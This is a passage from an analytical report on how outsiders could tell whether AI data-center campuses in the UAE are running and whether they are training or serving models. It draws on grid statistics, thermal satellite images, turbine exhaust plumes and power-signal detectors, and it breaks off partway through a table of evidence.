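Descriptions of the 3.3 GW Al Nouf plant have changed in a similar way. MEED's *Abu Dhabi receives Al-Nouf prequalifications* recalls that early reports counted it among the plants for AI. By March 2026, EWEC was presenting it as a way to steady a grid with more and more solar power. Both descriptions can be true, because electricity from all these plants mixes in the same grid. Adding up every plant ever linked to AI would therefore overestimate the campus's supply.

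In Ajman, treating a power plant's capacity as a data center's demand could cause a large error. The emirate's utility has reserved turbines for a 2.6 GW gas plant, according to MEED's *EtihadWE reserves turbines for 2.6GW Ajman plant* (2026). Khazna's data center there would need about 140 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4, or about 5% of the plant's capacity.

Other large users can share a power line with a campus. The Al Nouf site is planned as a hub for both power and water, according to Enerdata's *EWEC receives proposals for 3.3 GW Al Nouf 1 CCGT project (UAE)* (2026). A desalination plant that produces 900,000 cubic meters of water a day, at 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, draws about 130 MW, nearly as much as the Ajman data center. An aluminum smelter that makes 1.5 million metric tons a year, at 14 megawatt-hours per ton, draws 2.4 GW, well above all of Stargate UAE. A large group of lines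 near a campus is therefore weak evidence of the campus's power demand until the observer has traced where they end.

Indoor substations make it harder to estimate capacity by comparison with similar sites. They often use gas-insulated switchgear, which takes up much less ground than open-air equipment, so an American substation is a poor reference for judging their size. Because transformers give off heat, some indoor substations leave them in open bays along a wall, where a high-resolution image might show them. If the roof covers everything, the cooling equipment is probably a better guide to capacity.

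A correctly identified substation may still be mostly idle. A utility may build it for the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE when only the first 200 MW of the campus is ready, because adding transformers later is disruptive. Turbines can also sit unused, and only exhaust or heat would show that they are running.

### How far a campus would stand out in grid statistics

Grid statistics avoid the problem of working out which equipment serves which user, but a campus has to be large enough to be noticeable in them. EWEC's peak load was 16.39 GW in 2022, and the company expected 21.6 GW by 2029, according to the energy newsletter MEES. The table compares the campus with the 2029 forecast, assuming that the campus's announced figures refer to IT power.

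| Load | Total power at a peak PUE of 1.4 | Equivalent share of EWEC's forecast 2029 peak |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, 200 MW | 0.28 GW | 1.3% |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 1.4 GW | 6.5% |
| Whole campus, 5 GW | 7 GW | 32% |

The first phase would be almost impossible to pick out. EWEC's forecast implies growth of about 0.74 GW a year, so its 0.28 GW is less than five months of ordinary growth, and one unusually hot week could hide it. Stargate UAE would add nearly two years' growth, which an analyst might notice if it arrived quickly, and the whole campus would be obvious.

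The UAE used 173 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to Chambers, or 19.7 GW on average. A constant 5 GW load would be a quarter of that, which matches the share that Zanon reported. If the 5 GW covers only IT equipment and overheads add 30%, the share rises to a third.

A campus's load would be easiest to see in winter electricity demand, because air-conditioning drives the Gulf's summer peak while servers draw much the same power all year, apart from the rapid swings that training can cause. If the winter minimum were 8 GW, a steady 1.2 GW load would raise it by 15%. An observer would need hourly or at least daily demand figures to see this, and a new smelter would have much the same effect.

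The campus would be visible much sooner in figures for data centers alone. Chambers cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that all UAE data centers used about 3 TWh in 2025 and will use just over 6 TWh in 2030. The first phase in Abu Dhabi, running at full power all year, would use 1.75 TWh before cooling, more than half the 2025 total. Stargate UAE's full gigawatt would use 8.8 TWh, more than Wood Mackenzie expects all the country's data centers to use in 2030. Unless that forecast is far too low, much of Stargate UAE will be unfinished or underused in 2030.

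## Telling whether a campus is running

Cooling and power equipment show how much electricity a campus could use, but a fully equipped campus may use almost none. The roof of a new hall looks the same whether the hall is empty, partly filled, full of idle servers or running at full load. Heat can also mislead an observer during commissioning, which the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi are only now entering. Engineers commonly test cooling with load banks, large electric heaters that stand in for the servers, so a hall can draw 100 MW and give off 100 MW of heat before anyone has installed a chip.

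Data centers in normal service also run below capacity. Estimates of server use vary so widely that *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* gives its main results under four load scenarios. Because designers leave headroom, the percentage of capacity in use is usually lower for a whole facility than for its servers. Modeling cited in the same study puts the difference at 9 to 18 percentage points. If the servers at Ajman averaged 80% of their rated power, the site might average 62% to 71% of its total capacity.

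Even a high power draw doesn't prove that the servers are doing useful work. *Dynamic Stability Assessment of Grid-Connected Data Centers Powered by Small Modular Reactors* (2026), a simulation study, assumes that idle servers use half their peak power. On that assumption, 100 MW of idle servers would draw as much power as 50 MW of servers at full load. AI chips probably use a smaller share of their peak power when idle than the ordinary processors in that model, but they still produce heat.

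Optical images help little at this stage because they can show that the chillers have arrived, but not whether the fans are turning. Vehicles are ambiguous evidence because building work often continues after a site opens. In October 2025, when Colossus in Memphis was already operating, the Federation of American Scientists found rows of parked cars at the site beside an unpaved lot that was probably for storage or construction. Parked cars will be even weaker evidence in Abu Dhabi if crews are building the next phase beside the finished halls.

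### What a thermal image measures

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and it gives off more as it warms:

Radiated power per square meter = emissivity × σ × temperature⁴

Temperature is in kelvins, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and emissivity is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. A thermal satellite measures the part of this radiation that reaches it in a certain band of wavelengths. The analyst corrects for the atmosphere, assumes an emissivity and calculates the temperature. Paint and concrete usually have an emissivity of around 0.9, but that of bare metal can be far lower, which can make the metal look tens of degrees colder than it is.

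Comparing two parts of one image is therefore safer than trusting the temperatures themselves. *HeatMat* (2026), a study of heat in cities, compared a simulation of a Detroit district with a Landsat thermal image. The patterns of warm and cool areas were similar, but the absolute temperatures differed, possibly because the Landsat data lacked these corrections.

Even a correct surface temperature isn't enough to calculate a campus's heat output. Ajman's 100 MW of IT power, spread over 100,000 square meters, comes to 1,000 W per square meter. If the roof had to radiate all that heat on a 27°C night, it would reach about 130°C. Real roofs stay far cooler because the cooling system carries the heat outside, and most of it leaves in moving air.

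In field measurements near Phoenix, air left the condensers of air-cooled data centers 14 to 25°F (8 to 14°C) warmer than the surrounding air, according to Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). At that rise, removing 100 MW of heat takes 7 to 13 metric tons of air every second. Thermal satellites use wavelengths that air barely absorbs, so they record the fans, coils and metal housings below the warm plume rather than the plume itself.

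Those surfaces are a poor guide to load, because a chiller can remove twice as much heat by moving twice as much air at the same temperature. Counting warm chillers might work better. In the simulation study's model, the number of running chillers rises and falls with the load. If a real site worked that way and 22 of its 55 chillers were warm, it would be using roughly 40% of its cooling capacity. But an operator can instead run every chiller at part load, and then all 55 would look slightly warm.

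### Why night images are better

Midday sun in the desert also delivers about a thousand watts per square meter, roughly as much as the servers at the Ajman site would at full power. The sun heats the roof, the sand and any idle chillers directly, while most of the servers' heat leaves in air that the satellite can't detect. Some sensors also pick up reflected sunlight, which includes some mid-wave infrared. HotSat-1, SatVu's first thermal satellite, worked in that band, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*.

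Both problems disappear at night. Sand cools quickly under a clear sky, while a working chiller stays warm. Concrete and asphalt hold the day's heat for hours, so the best time to observe would be just before dawn.

SatVu's current satellite, HotSat-2, crosses the equator at noon local time, according to the World Meteorological Organization's satellite database. It therefore passes over the Gulf near noon and again near midnight. Noon is almost the worst time of day for telling whether a campus is running, so an observer should request the midnight pass.

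The weather affects night images too. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) points out that in halls with both air and liquid cooling, the demand for cooling depends on outdoor conditions as well as computing. Chillers may look busier on a hot night even if the servers' load hasn't changed, so an observer should compare nights with similar air temperatures. Correcting for temperature differences would be hard because measurements of cooling power at AI data centers are rarely public.

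### Free thermal images and HotSat-2

Landsat provides free thermal images at 100 m resolution, and each of its satellites returns every 16 days. The Ajman site covers about 10 of these pixels. If its chillers occupied a total of 2,200 square meters and were 10°C warmer than their surroundings, they would make a pixel look about 2.2°C warmer if they all fell within it. Spread evenly over five pixels, they would warm each by only about 0.4°C, which a change in roof paint or soil moisture could hide. Landsat also takes most of its images in mid-morning, when the sun is already heating the ground. Its thermal images might reveal a very large campus warming up over several months, but probably not a single hall.

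At HotSat-2's resolution of 3.5 m, Ajman covers about 8,000 pixels, and a large chiller might cover three. That should be enough to tell a warm row of chillers from a cold one. One scene covers 16 square kilometers, so the whole Abu Dhabi campus would need at least two scenes.

### What SatVu has published

SatVu sells thermal images to investors as a way to find out when a data center starts operating. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the start of operations is often visible "days or weeks before public announcements" and that images show which substation units and cooling equipment are under load. ADS Group's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2* calls thermal data the only kind that can give a "definitive answer" on how much of a site's capacity is in use. These are vendor claims, and neither page gives an error rate or compares an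 image with electricity records. SatVu also promises continuous monitoring "regardless of weather", but one satellite that can't see through cloud could not provide that.

SatVu's example is a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. Satellite Evolution's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025) presented the image in December 2025 as showing "near-real-time activity". But SatVu's HotSat-1 satellite had stopped working in December 2023, and its HotSat-2 had not yet launched. If a SatVu satellite took the image, the image was about two years old or more when the company released it.

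A single image of a site known to be running is also a weak test. Bitcoin miners in Texas often switch off when electricity is expensive, so comparing images taken with the machines on and off would have shown how much the heat pattern changes.

The first images from HotSat-2 show three energy sites and no data center. One image is a more useful test because it can be compared with an outside event. According to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), the satellite photographed the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on April 25, two days before the government announced its first refined products from domestic crude. But parts of a refinery reach hundreds of degrees, whereas a data center chiller's exhaust may be only 10°C warmer than the air. When SatVu launched HotSat-2, its chief executive said it was designed to measure "what is operating, what's idle". That is plausible for a refinery,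 but SatVu has not yet publicly demonstrated it for a data center.

Outside researchers could try this with HotSat-1's archive, which includes day and night images. The European Space Agency is offering them the archive under its *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1*. They would need to find a data center in the archive whose power use in 2023 is known.

### Studies of heat around data centers

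The Phoenix measurements are the best published evidence on heat from data centers in a desert. Between June 18 and October 25, 2025, researchers drove cars fitted with temperature sensors upwind and downwind of four sites, from a 36 MW building in Mesa to a 169 MW campus in Chandler. The downwind air was on average 1.3 to 1.6°F (0.7 to 0.9°C) warmer, and at most 4°F (2.2°C) warmer, with the effect detectable up to a third of a mile away. According to Facilities Dive, the *Journal of Engineering for Sustainable Buildings and Cities* published the results as *Data Center Waste Heat as an Emerging Urban Thermal Hazard*.

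The study shows that a working air-cooled data center measurably warms the air even in a hot desert. Its sensors measured air temperature, while thermal satellites measure surface temperature, so it doesn't show that a satellite could detect the warming. The university's account also gives the sites' capacities rather than their loads on the days of the drives, so an observer can't use it to convert a temperature difference into megawatts.

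*The data heat island effect*, a much more widely reported preprint led by Andrea Marinoni of the University of Cambridge, did use satellite data. It found that land surfaces around more than 6,000 data centers were about 2°C warmer on average, and up to 9°C warmer in some cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the effect extended about 10 km and that the study had not yet been peer-reviewed. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data-center industry, notes that the paper only implies that waste heat is the cause. Masley, a blogger, thinks the warming almost certainly comes from replacing open land with a building, and that any large building would have the same effect.

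Masley's explanation is much more likely. If 100 MW of heat from a data center spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 km, each square meter would get about 0.3 W, compared with 1,000 W from the midday sun. In the Gulf, a new pale roof could even be cooler by day than the sand it replaced. A change in surface temperature since construction would therefore reflect the building rather than the computing inside it.

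### Exhaust from gas turbines

Gas turbines on or near a site give clearer evidence of use. They emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), including nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can detect because it absorbs particular wavelengths of sunlight. Two studies in 2026 looked for nitrogen dioxide over the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power Colossus 2.

Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over the United States every hour in pixels of about 2 by 4.5 km. They rotated the measurements to align the wind direction, averaged them over two weeks, and subtracted the pollution from before the turbines were there. They then calculated the turbines' NOx emissions from the wind speed and the remaining gas. Tests on seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys showed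 that the method underestimated emissions by a factor of 1.78 on average, so the researchers scaled their results up.

The first detected plume dates from December 2025. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kg an hour. Emissions rose later than installed turbine capacity, which suggests that some turbines stood idle at first. Counting turbines in a photograph would not have shown this difference between capacity and use.

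In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) confirmed the plume with TEMPO and with TROPOMI, an instrument with global coverage. Nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines, measured relative to the surrounding area, rose by about half from April to July. The TROPOMI increase was the most unusual among 656 US urban locations. The researchers found no increase at a large campus under construction in Louisiana, so construction alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

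The two studies' emissions estimates differ. Qiang and colleagues estimated 216 kg an hour from the turbine models and their running times, a quarter of the satellite-based figure. Gas deliveries to the site later in the summer implied 181 to 309 kg an hour, which supports the lower estimate.

The gap matters for estimating load. In the inventory, which gives the lower estimate, turbines without catalytic equipment to remove NOx emit about 0.46 kg per megawatt-hour and account for nearly all the NOx. At that rate, the satellite-based figure of 870 kg an hour would mean these turbines were generating about 1,900 MW, twice their average installed capacity over the period. The inventory's 216 kg an hour would mean about 460 MW, which is possible. Either the satellite-based figure is too high or the turbines emitted more NOx per megawatt-hour than the inventory assumes. The plume is good evidence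 that the turbines were running, but an observer with no other information could be wrong about their output by a factor of four.

Turbines with catalytic equipment would be much harder to detect. Qiang and colleagues put the detection limit at about 100 kg an hour under the conditions at Southaven. Turbines without the equipment would reach that limit at about 220 MW, while those with it emit about 0.04 kg per megawatt-hour and would reach it at about 2.5 GW. Gauld and colleagues likewise found that they could not have detected the emissions allowed by Mississippi's permit for 41 permanent turbines.

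The satellite instrument TROPOMI covers the Gulf, but TEMPO doesn't. Looking for exhaust plumes would suit a campus with its own turbines, but the Abu Dhabi campus will probably get most of its electricity through the grid. A plume over the Al Dhafra gas plant would show that the plant was running, but not whether the campus was using its power. If a campus's own turbines stopped, the campus might have switched to grid power.

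### Drones, radar and power records

Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to tell when a data center is operating. A drone can get close enough to film turning fans and to compare the temperatures of individual machines. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that a government can refuse access to its airspace. The UAE very probably would do so beside an air base.

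Radar can't detect use directly, because a finished hall reflects radio pulses the same way whether its servers are on or off. Comparing radar images over time can reveal deliveries, moved containers or new equipment outside. Like the presence of vehicles, these changes would show that people were active at the site, but not that the servers had power.

Electricity records would be better evidence than any of these images. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a data center's load as high, continuous and nearly the same by day and night. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories have similar loads, but that matters less when the observer already knows what the building is. But getting the records normally requires the utility's cooperation.

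| Sign | Running or idle? | Level of load? | Main problem in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night thermal images at 3.5 m | Probably, if the heat persists for weeks after commissioning | Perhaps roughly | Nobody has published a test |
| Free thermal images at 100 m | Possibly, at a very large campus | No | Mostly taken by day |
| Nitrogen dioxide | Yes, for large on-site turbines without catalytic equipment | Within a factor of about four | Most power may come from the grid |
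| Drone video and thermal images | Yes | Perhaps roughly | No access to the airspace |
| Optical images, vehicles and radar | No | No | Construction nearby causes similar activity |
| The site's electricity records | Yes | Yes | Requires the utility's cooperation |

### No published error rate

Early papers on verifying AI agreements differed over how easily outsiders could detect a hidden data center. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, called infrared imaging "particularly promising" because the heat from computing hardware is hard to mask. They added that an operator could get around it by pumping the heat into a large body of water, which a coastal campus such as Oxagon could do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that covert data centers might be hard to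 detect and expected tracking AI chips to be more reliable.

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for estimating a data center's load from orbit. Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 applies to capacity, and the roughly 19% uncertainty in Gauld and colleagues' average applies to turbine emissions. The other study's estimate lies far outside that 19% range. Nobody seems to have published a satellite test of a data center's load in a desert either. The Phoenix study took place in the most similar climate, but its sensors were on cars.

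Ajman would be a good place for a first test. Its IT capacity is public, it has a hot desert climate, and Khazna says it is close to delivery. An observer who ordered midnight thermal images now might still capture the chillers before they start running, and could then follow them through commissioning and into service. Calculating an error rate from those images would also require Khazna's or the utility's records of the site's power use on the same nights.

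## Telling training from inference

A running campus may be training models, answering requests or doing both, and its average heat output can look much the same in each case. The cases differ in how the campus's power draw changes from second to second.

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then combine their results before any can start the next step. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging results, so the whole cluster's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips doing inference handle requests that arrive at different times, so most of their ups and downs in power cancel out. If 10,000 servers each swing by 1 kW in step, the total swings by 10 MW. If they swing independently, the total typically varies by only about 100 kW, because the combined fluctuation grows with the square root of the number of servers.

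*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from cloud data centers showing that training clusters had only about 3% spare power at their peaks, because their chips peaked together, while inference clusters had about 21%.

### The size and timing of the swings

Published figures agree better on the timing of power dips during training than on their size. NASPI (2026), a North American forum on grid sensors, puts training steps at 0.1 to 1 Hz, or one every 1 to 10 seconds. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume 0.5 to 1.5 Hz and an average drop of 30% while the chips exchange results. But according to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters can shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. Software probably explains part of the gap, since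 some runs exchange results while still calculating, which makes the dips shallower.

Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026) put the swings at tens of megawatts in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*. They expect smaller swings from inference because fewer servers work in step. If one training run used all of the first 200 MW at Stargate UAE, a 30% drop would be 60 MW, and a drop of 80% to 95% would be 160 to 190 MW.

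The best field evidence comes from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. Its engineers noticed unexplained power swings at a data center's substation after a nearby line went out. The swings looked like grid instability at first, but longer records showed that the load itself was cycling (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, 2026). It cycled at about 0.40 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, 2026). A later paper, *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026), describes the site as a 100 MW AI training load whose pattern can change completely every few days as the operator changes jobs and settings.

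Swings this large can destabilize a grid, so utilities have begun to limit them. Southern Company, another US utility, caps a facility's swings at 10 MW for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. For a load that switches between two power levels, Krajacic and colleagues' model gives the size of the main swing:

Amplitude = (2 × drop in power / π) × sin(π × share of each cycle at high power)

A load that drops by 60 MW and spends 65% of each cycle at high power has an amplitude of 34 MW, more than three times Southern Company's limit. A campus under such a limit would have to smooth its load, though it is unclear whether Abu Dhabi has one. Meta already smooths the load of a 150 MW cluster of 83,000 GB200 chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) reports that software completely removed the training pulses from the cluster's power draw.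 A smooth load is therefore not evidence of inference, although a strong rhythm is evidence of training.

### The October 2026 detector

Training and inference are fairly easy to tell apart with a sensor on the chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the cable and took 10 million readings a second. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models their classifier had not seen. But inspectors are unlikely to be able to attach a probe to each of 96,000 chips.

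*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter on the power supply to a rack or a whole facility is enough to detect training. It assumes that the inspector owns the meter and that the operator can't tamper with it. The meter's readings combine many jobs, and the power equipment between those jobs and the meter may blur the signal.

The researchers had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. Their model of a training run's power use comes from Ko and Zhu. Each step has a high-power phase that lasts 55% to 80% of its length, followed by a drop of about 30%, and steps vary randomly in length. The researchers added a slow drift in the timing of the steps because overheating chips and congested networks can slow a real run for seconds to hours.

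In the simulated training facility, one large run takes 90% of the AI power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt finished models to particular tasks, share the rest. In the comparison facility, inference replaces the large run and the small jobs stay. The researchers deliberately gave this inference bigger power fluctuations than training in the relevant frequency range, but no steady rhythm.

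The detector uses the Viterbi algorithm, a method of finding the most likely path through noisy data, which researchers have also used to follow drifting tones in sonar and gravitational-wave signals. It works on five minutes of readings at a time:

1. It cuts the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame, it calculates how much the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
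3. It compares each frequency with the median for that frame. The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio, so a frequency ten times as strong as the median has a contrast of 2.3.
4. It finds the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that has the highest score:

Score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / number of frames

The subtraction makes the path follow a slow drift instead of jumping between random peaks. Training leaves a strong line that the path can stay on, while inference leaves only scattered peaks. In one example, an inference trace scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 for declaring training.

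With the threshold set so that 1% of inference traces would cause a false alarm, the tracker found all 200 simulated training runs when the frequency drift was moderate and 96% when it was extreme. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs when there was no drift, but only 23% at a level of drift where the tracker found every run.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a site doing only permitted work would trigger about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. The researchers therefore also combined the results over a whole day. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

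The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second was just as bad, because the highs and lows of a one-second step cancel out. A billing meter that records energy every 15 minutes would therefore be too coarse, and some of an operator's own records might be too. Meta's rack power supplies, for example, report a running average over one second, and its system logs that average only every few seconds.

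Kimpson and colleagues also found that hiding a training run was usually ineffective or expensive, although some disguised runs escaped detection for a full day.

### How far to trust a simulated test

The detection rates depend on how accurate the simulation is. The training half has some support, since Ko and Zhu took its settings from published measurements, and engineers at Amazon and Meta told them that the results matched their experience. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real inference. If real inference is more rhythmic than they assumed, false alarms will be more common.

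A company that runs a model over a large stored dataset, for example to evaluate the model, can repeat the same operations in step across many chips. The researchers warn that such work may look like training. They also measured a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz from the power controller of a single Nvidia A100 chip, a range that includes the 0.40 Hz rhythm at Dominion's training site. The rhythms from separate chips' controllers should mostly cancel out in a large cluster, so the match may well be a coincidence, but it shows why a meter reading needs other evidence to support it.

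The limited frequency range is another weakness. The researchers tested rhythms as slow as 0.35 Hz, which covers Dominion's 0.40 Hz. But a training run with steps longer than about 3.3 seconds would fall below the search band, and NASPI's range includes steps of up to 10 seconds. An inspector could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames, but the published detection rates don't cover those rhythms.

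NASPI notes that power profiles from data centers are very hard to get. Vercellino and colleagues have published measurements of the power use of H100 chips, taken ten times a second, during training, fine-tuning and inference. The readings are frequent enough to check parts of the simulation, but they come from jobs on at most 16 servers with four chips each. Kimpson and colleagues plan a test with many chips and an external meter. Until someone runs such a test, the method is promising but unproven at a real facility.

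### Why satellites miss the rhythm

The tracker needs at least 172,800 readings a day. HotSat-2 passes over the Gulf about twice a day, and each image records one instant. Two images could catch a high-power phase and a dip, but nobody could tell the pair from an ordinary change in load.

Even a satellite that filmed the campus continuously would not detect individual training steps, because the cooling system averages out their heat. If the power draw of a 100 MW hall drops by 30 MW for 0.35 seconds in each one-second step, the chips produce about 10 megajoules less heat during each dip. That changes the temperature of 500 metric tons of cooling water by 0.005°C, whereas the air leaving a working chiller is roughly 10°C warmer than its surroundings. The water also takes far longer than one step to travel from the chips to the chillers, so warmer and cooler portions mix on the way. Measurements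 of gas turbine exhaust don't show the steps either, because analysts average them over days or weeks.

### Listening from elsewhere on the grid

The swings do leave the site through its power cables. When demand on a grid rises, generators slow down slightly until they produce more power, and the frequency falls everywhere on the grid. A campus whose load pulses once a second therefore makes the frequency pulse too, by a tiny amount. If all the generators respond together and nothing amplifies or damps the pulse, its size is:

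Change in frequency = grid frequency × power swing / (4π × inertia constant × generating capacity × rhythm)

The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply their full output. On a 50 Hz grid with 20 GW of generators (about the UAE's average demand) and a typical inertia constant of 4 seconds, a 34 MW swing once a second would move the frequency by about 0.002 Hz. The same swing at Dominion's slower rhythm would move it by about 0.004 Hz.

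Good grid sensors can resolve changes of this size, so an observer with a sensor plugged into a wall socket in another city might detect the rhythm. The pulse repeats up to 86,400 times a day, which would make it easier to separate from random noise. But nobody appears to have published a successful attempt.

Ko and Zhu's simulation supports the principle. They put seven 1 GW data centers on a simplified model of the grid in western North America, with a total load of 60.8 GW. The grid frequency swung by up to 0.2 Hz. Near 1 Hz, the match between the data centers' demand and the grid's frequency exceeded 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the model grid was already unstable near that frequency, so it amplified the swings. A well-run grid with one 200 MW training cluster would show a much weaker signal.

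In July 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia suddenly switched to backup power, taking about 3 GW off the grid. Ting Labs, which runs a network of 1.4 million sensors, reports that it monitored anomalies across the whole eastern US grid. That drop was about 50 times as large as a 60 MW swing in power use from training, and there is no known sensor network of similar density in the Gulf.

Whether a grid-frequency sensor can pick up a campus depends as much on where the grid's borders lie as on distance. A high-voltage link connects the UAE with Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and Oman at 50 Hz. Saudi Arabia's grid runs at 60 Hz and joins the link through converters that turn alternating current into direct current and back, according to Qualitrol (2013), a maker of grid-monitoring equipment. T&D World's *Super Grid Increases System Stability* (2012) gives the converters' capacity as 1,200 MW. Frequency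 changes don't normally pass through such converters, so a sensor in Qatar might pick up a campus in Abu Dhabi but probably not one in Riyadh.

Qualitrol also describes a natural oscillation between the northern and southern parts of the link. This oscillation could amplify power swings from training that have a similar frequency, or make them harder to recognize. These descriptions are more than a decade old, and the Gulf's power system has changed since.

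Even a clear signal might not identify the campus. Krajacic and colleagues show that the effect of a swing depends on where the load and the sensor are. A distant observer therefore can't easily work out the swing's size. Swings from two sites can also reinforce each other or partly cancel. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that a training job spread over several campuses makes their loads rise and fall on the same schedule. That shared timing would be useful evidence of a joint run to someone with a meter at each site, but it would make the source harder to locate with only one sensor in Doha.

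The local utility is in a much better position because it can measure the current going into the campus, as Dominion did. But *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing grid sensors can monitor these oscillations properly, which is still a research question in the United States.

A campus that ran entirely on its own turbines, with no grid connection, would leave no signal on the grid. If it used both turbines and the grid, the turbines and any batteries would absorb part of each swing in power demand. The Abu Dhabi campus will probably rely mainly on the grid, so sensors outside the campus could detect the rhythm of its demand unless the operator smooths it.

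### Where training and inference overlap

Even a perfect meter could not always separate training from inference, because some computing is both. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempted answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The chips writing the answers do the same work as chips serving customers, although the purpose is training, and on some runs this can be most of the computing. The power draw might look like that of ordinary inference, or it might shift over minutes as the chips alternate between writing answers and updating the model.

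The same problem arises when a company uses one model to write training material for another. A meter at the site running the first model would correctly register inference. The people drafting the agreement must decide whether that computing should count toward a limit on training.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for AI rules. Models can become more capable by using more compute when they answer, and methods of adapting finished models are getting more powerful. If training and inference also become more alike technically, classifiers like Gargiulo and Kulp's will have fewer differences to detect.

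A campus can also run training and inference at the same time. A facility runs a changing mix of jobs that occupy blocks of servers for hours to days, according to *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026). Kimpson and colleagues tested a site where one job took 90% of the AI power. If a training run took up only 20% of a campus, its power fluctuations would be a smaller part of the total load, and meters on individual halls would be more useful than a single meter for the whole campus.

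The mix of training and inference can change without new construction. Ardestani and colleagues state that Meta's cluster can do either. An operator could serve customers during the day and train at night, or give the whole site to a training run for three months, so an observer who correctly identified the use in January would know little about the use in March.

### Signs that outsiders can see

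Without a power signal, outsiders have to rely on circumstantial evidence.

Company statements are the easiest evidence to find and usually the vaguest. One example is the official promise of fast services within 3,200 km of Abu Dhabi. Light takes about 32 milliseconds to make a round trip over that distance in optical fiber, while a chatbot often takes seconds to write an answer. Being close to customers therefore isn't a strong reason to build in a particular country for most current uses, and the promise better reflects how the governments wanted to present the campus than what the chips will do. A company's statement that it trained a named model at a named site would be much better evidence, although it would come after the training was done.

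Customer contracts are more useful when the customer does only one kind of work. A regional bank or ministry that rents computing probably wants inference, perhaps with some fine-tuning, but a leading AI developer could want either training or inference. The contract terms would help tell which, though they are rarely public. Guaranteed response times suggest inference, and exclusive use of a whole building for several months suggests training.

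Chip type is usually weak evidence of whether a campus is used for training or inference. The GB200 chips in Meta's cluster are suited to both, as are most chips of that class. A hall filled with chips that could only do inference would be strong evidence of inference, but an outsider would have to learn about them from purchase records, not images.

Network equipment may be the best clue. Each chip in Meta's cluster has 800 gigabits a second of capacity for exchanging data with other chips, and only 200 for general traffic. The network between the chips uses 8% to 9% of the site's 150 MW. Serving a large model also needs fast links, but only within each group of chips that runs one copy. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 128-chip group whose outside connection can carry text but not the data that training exchanges. Very fast links joining tens of thousands of chips across several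 buildings would therefore point toward training. The cables run indoors or underground, so an observer would depend on tenders, supplier announcements and perhaps pictures of trenches.

The capacity of a campus's links to other cities can also be a clue. Sending 50 tokens (short pieces of text) a second to each of a million people takes only about 1.6 gigabits a second, at four bytes per token. A contract for thousands of times that capacity would suggest a use other than chat. That use could be a training run shared with another campus, but it could also be video, backups or ordinary cloud services.

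Daily load patterns would help distinguish training from inference, but outsiders can't see them. Inference load follows user demand, with clear daily and weekly cycles, while a training run looks almost flat from hour to hour, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026). The inference pattern would be flatter if customers were spread across many time zones or the operator filled quiet hours with other jobs. In the Gulf, hot afternoons also raise the power used for cooling, so an analyst would have to separate IT power from the rest or compare winter days. Two thermal images a day, one of them taken near noon, are a poor substitute for load data.

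| Sign | Would suggest training | Would suggest inference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statements | A named model trained at the site | A named service running there | Low, unless specific |
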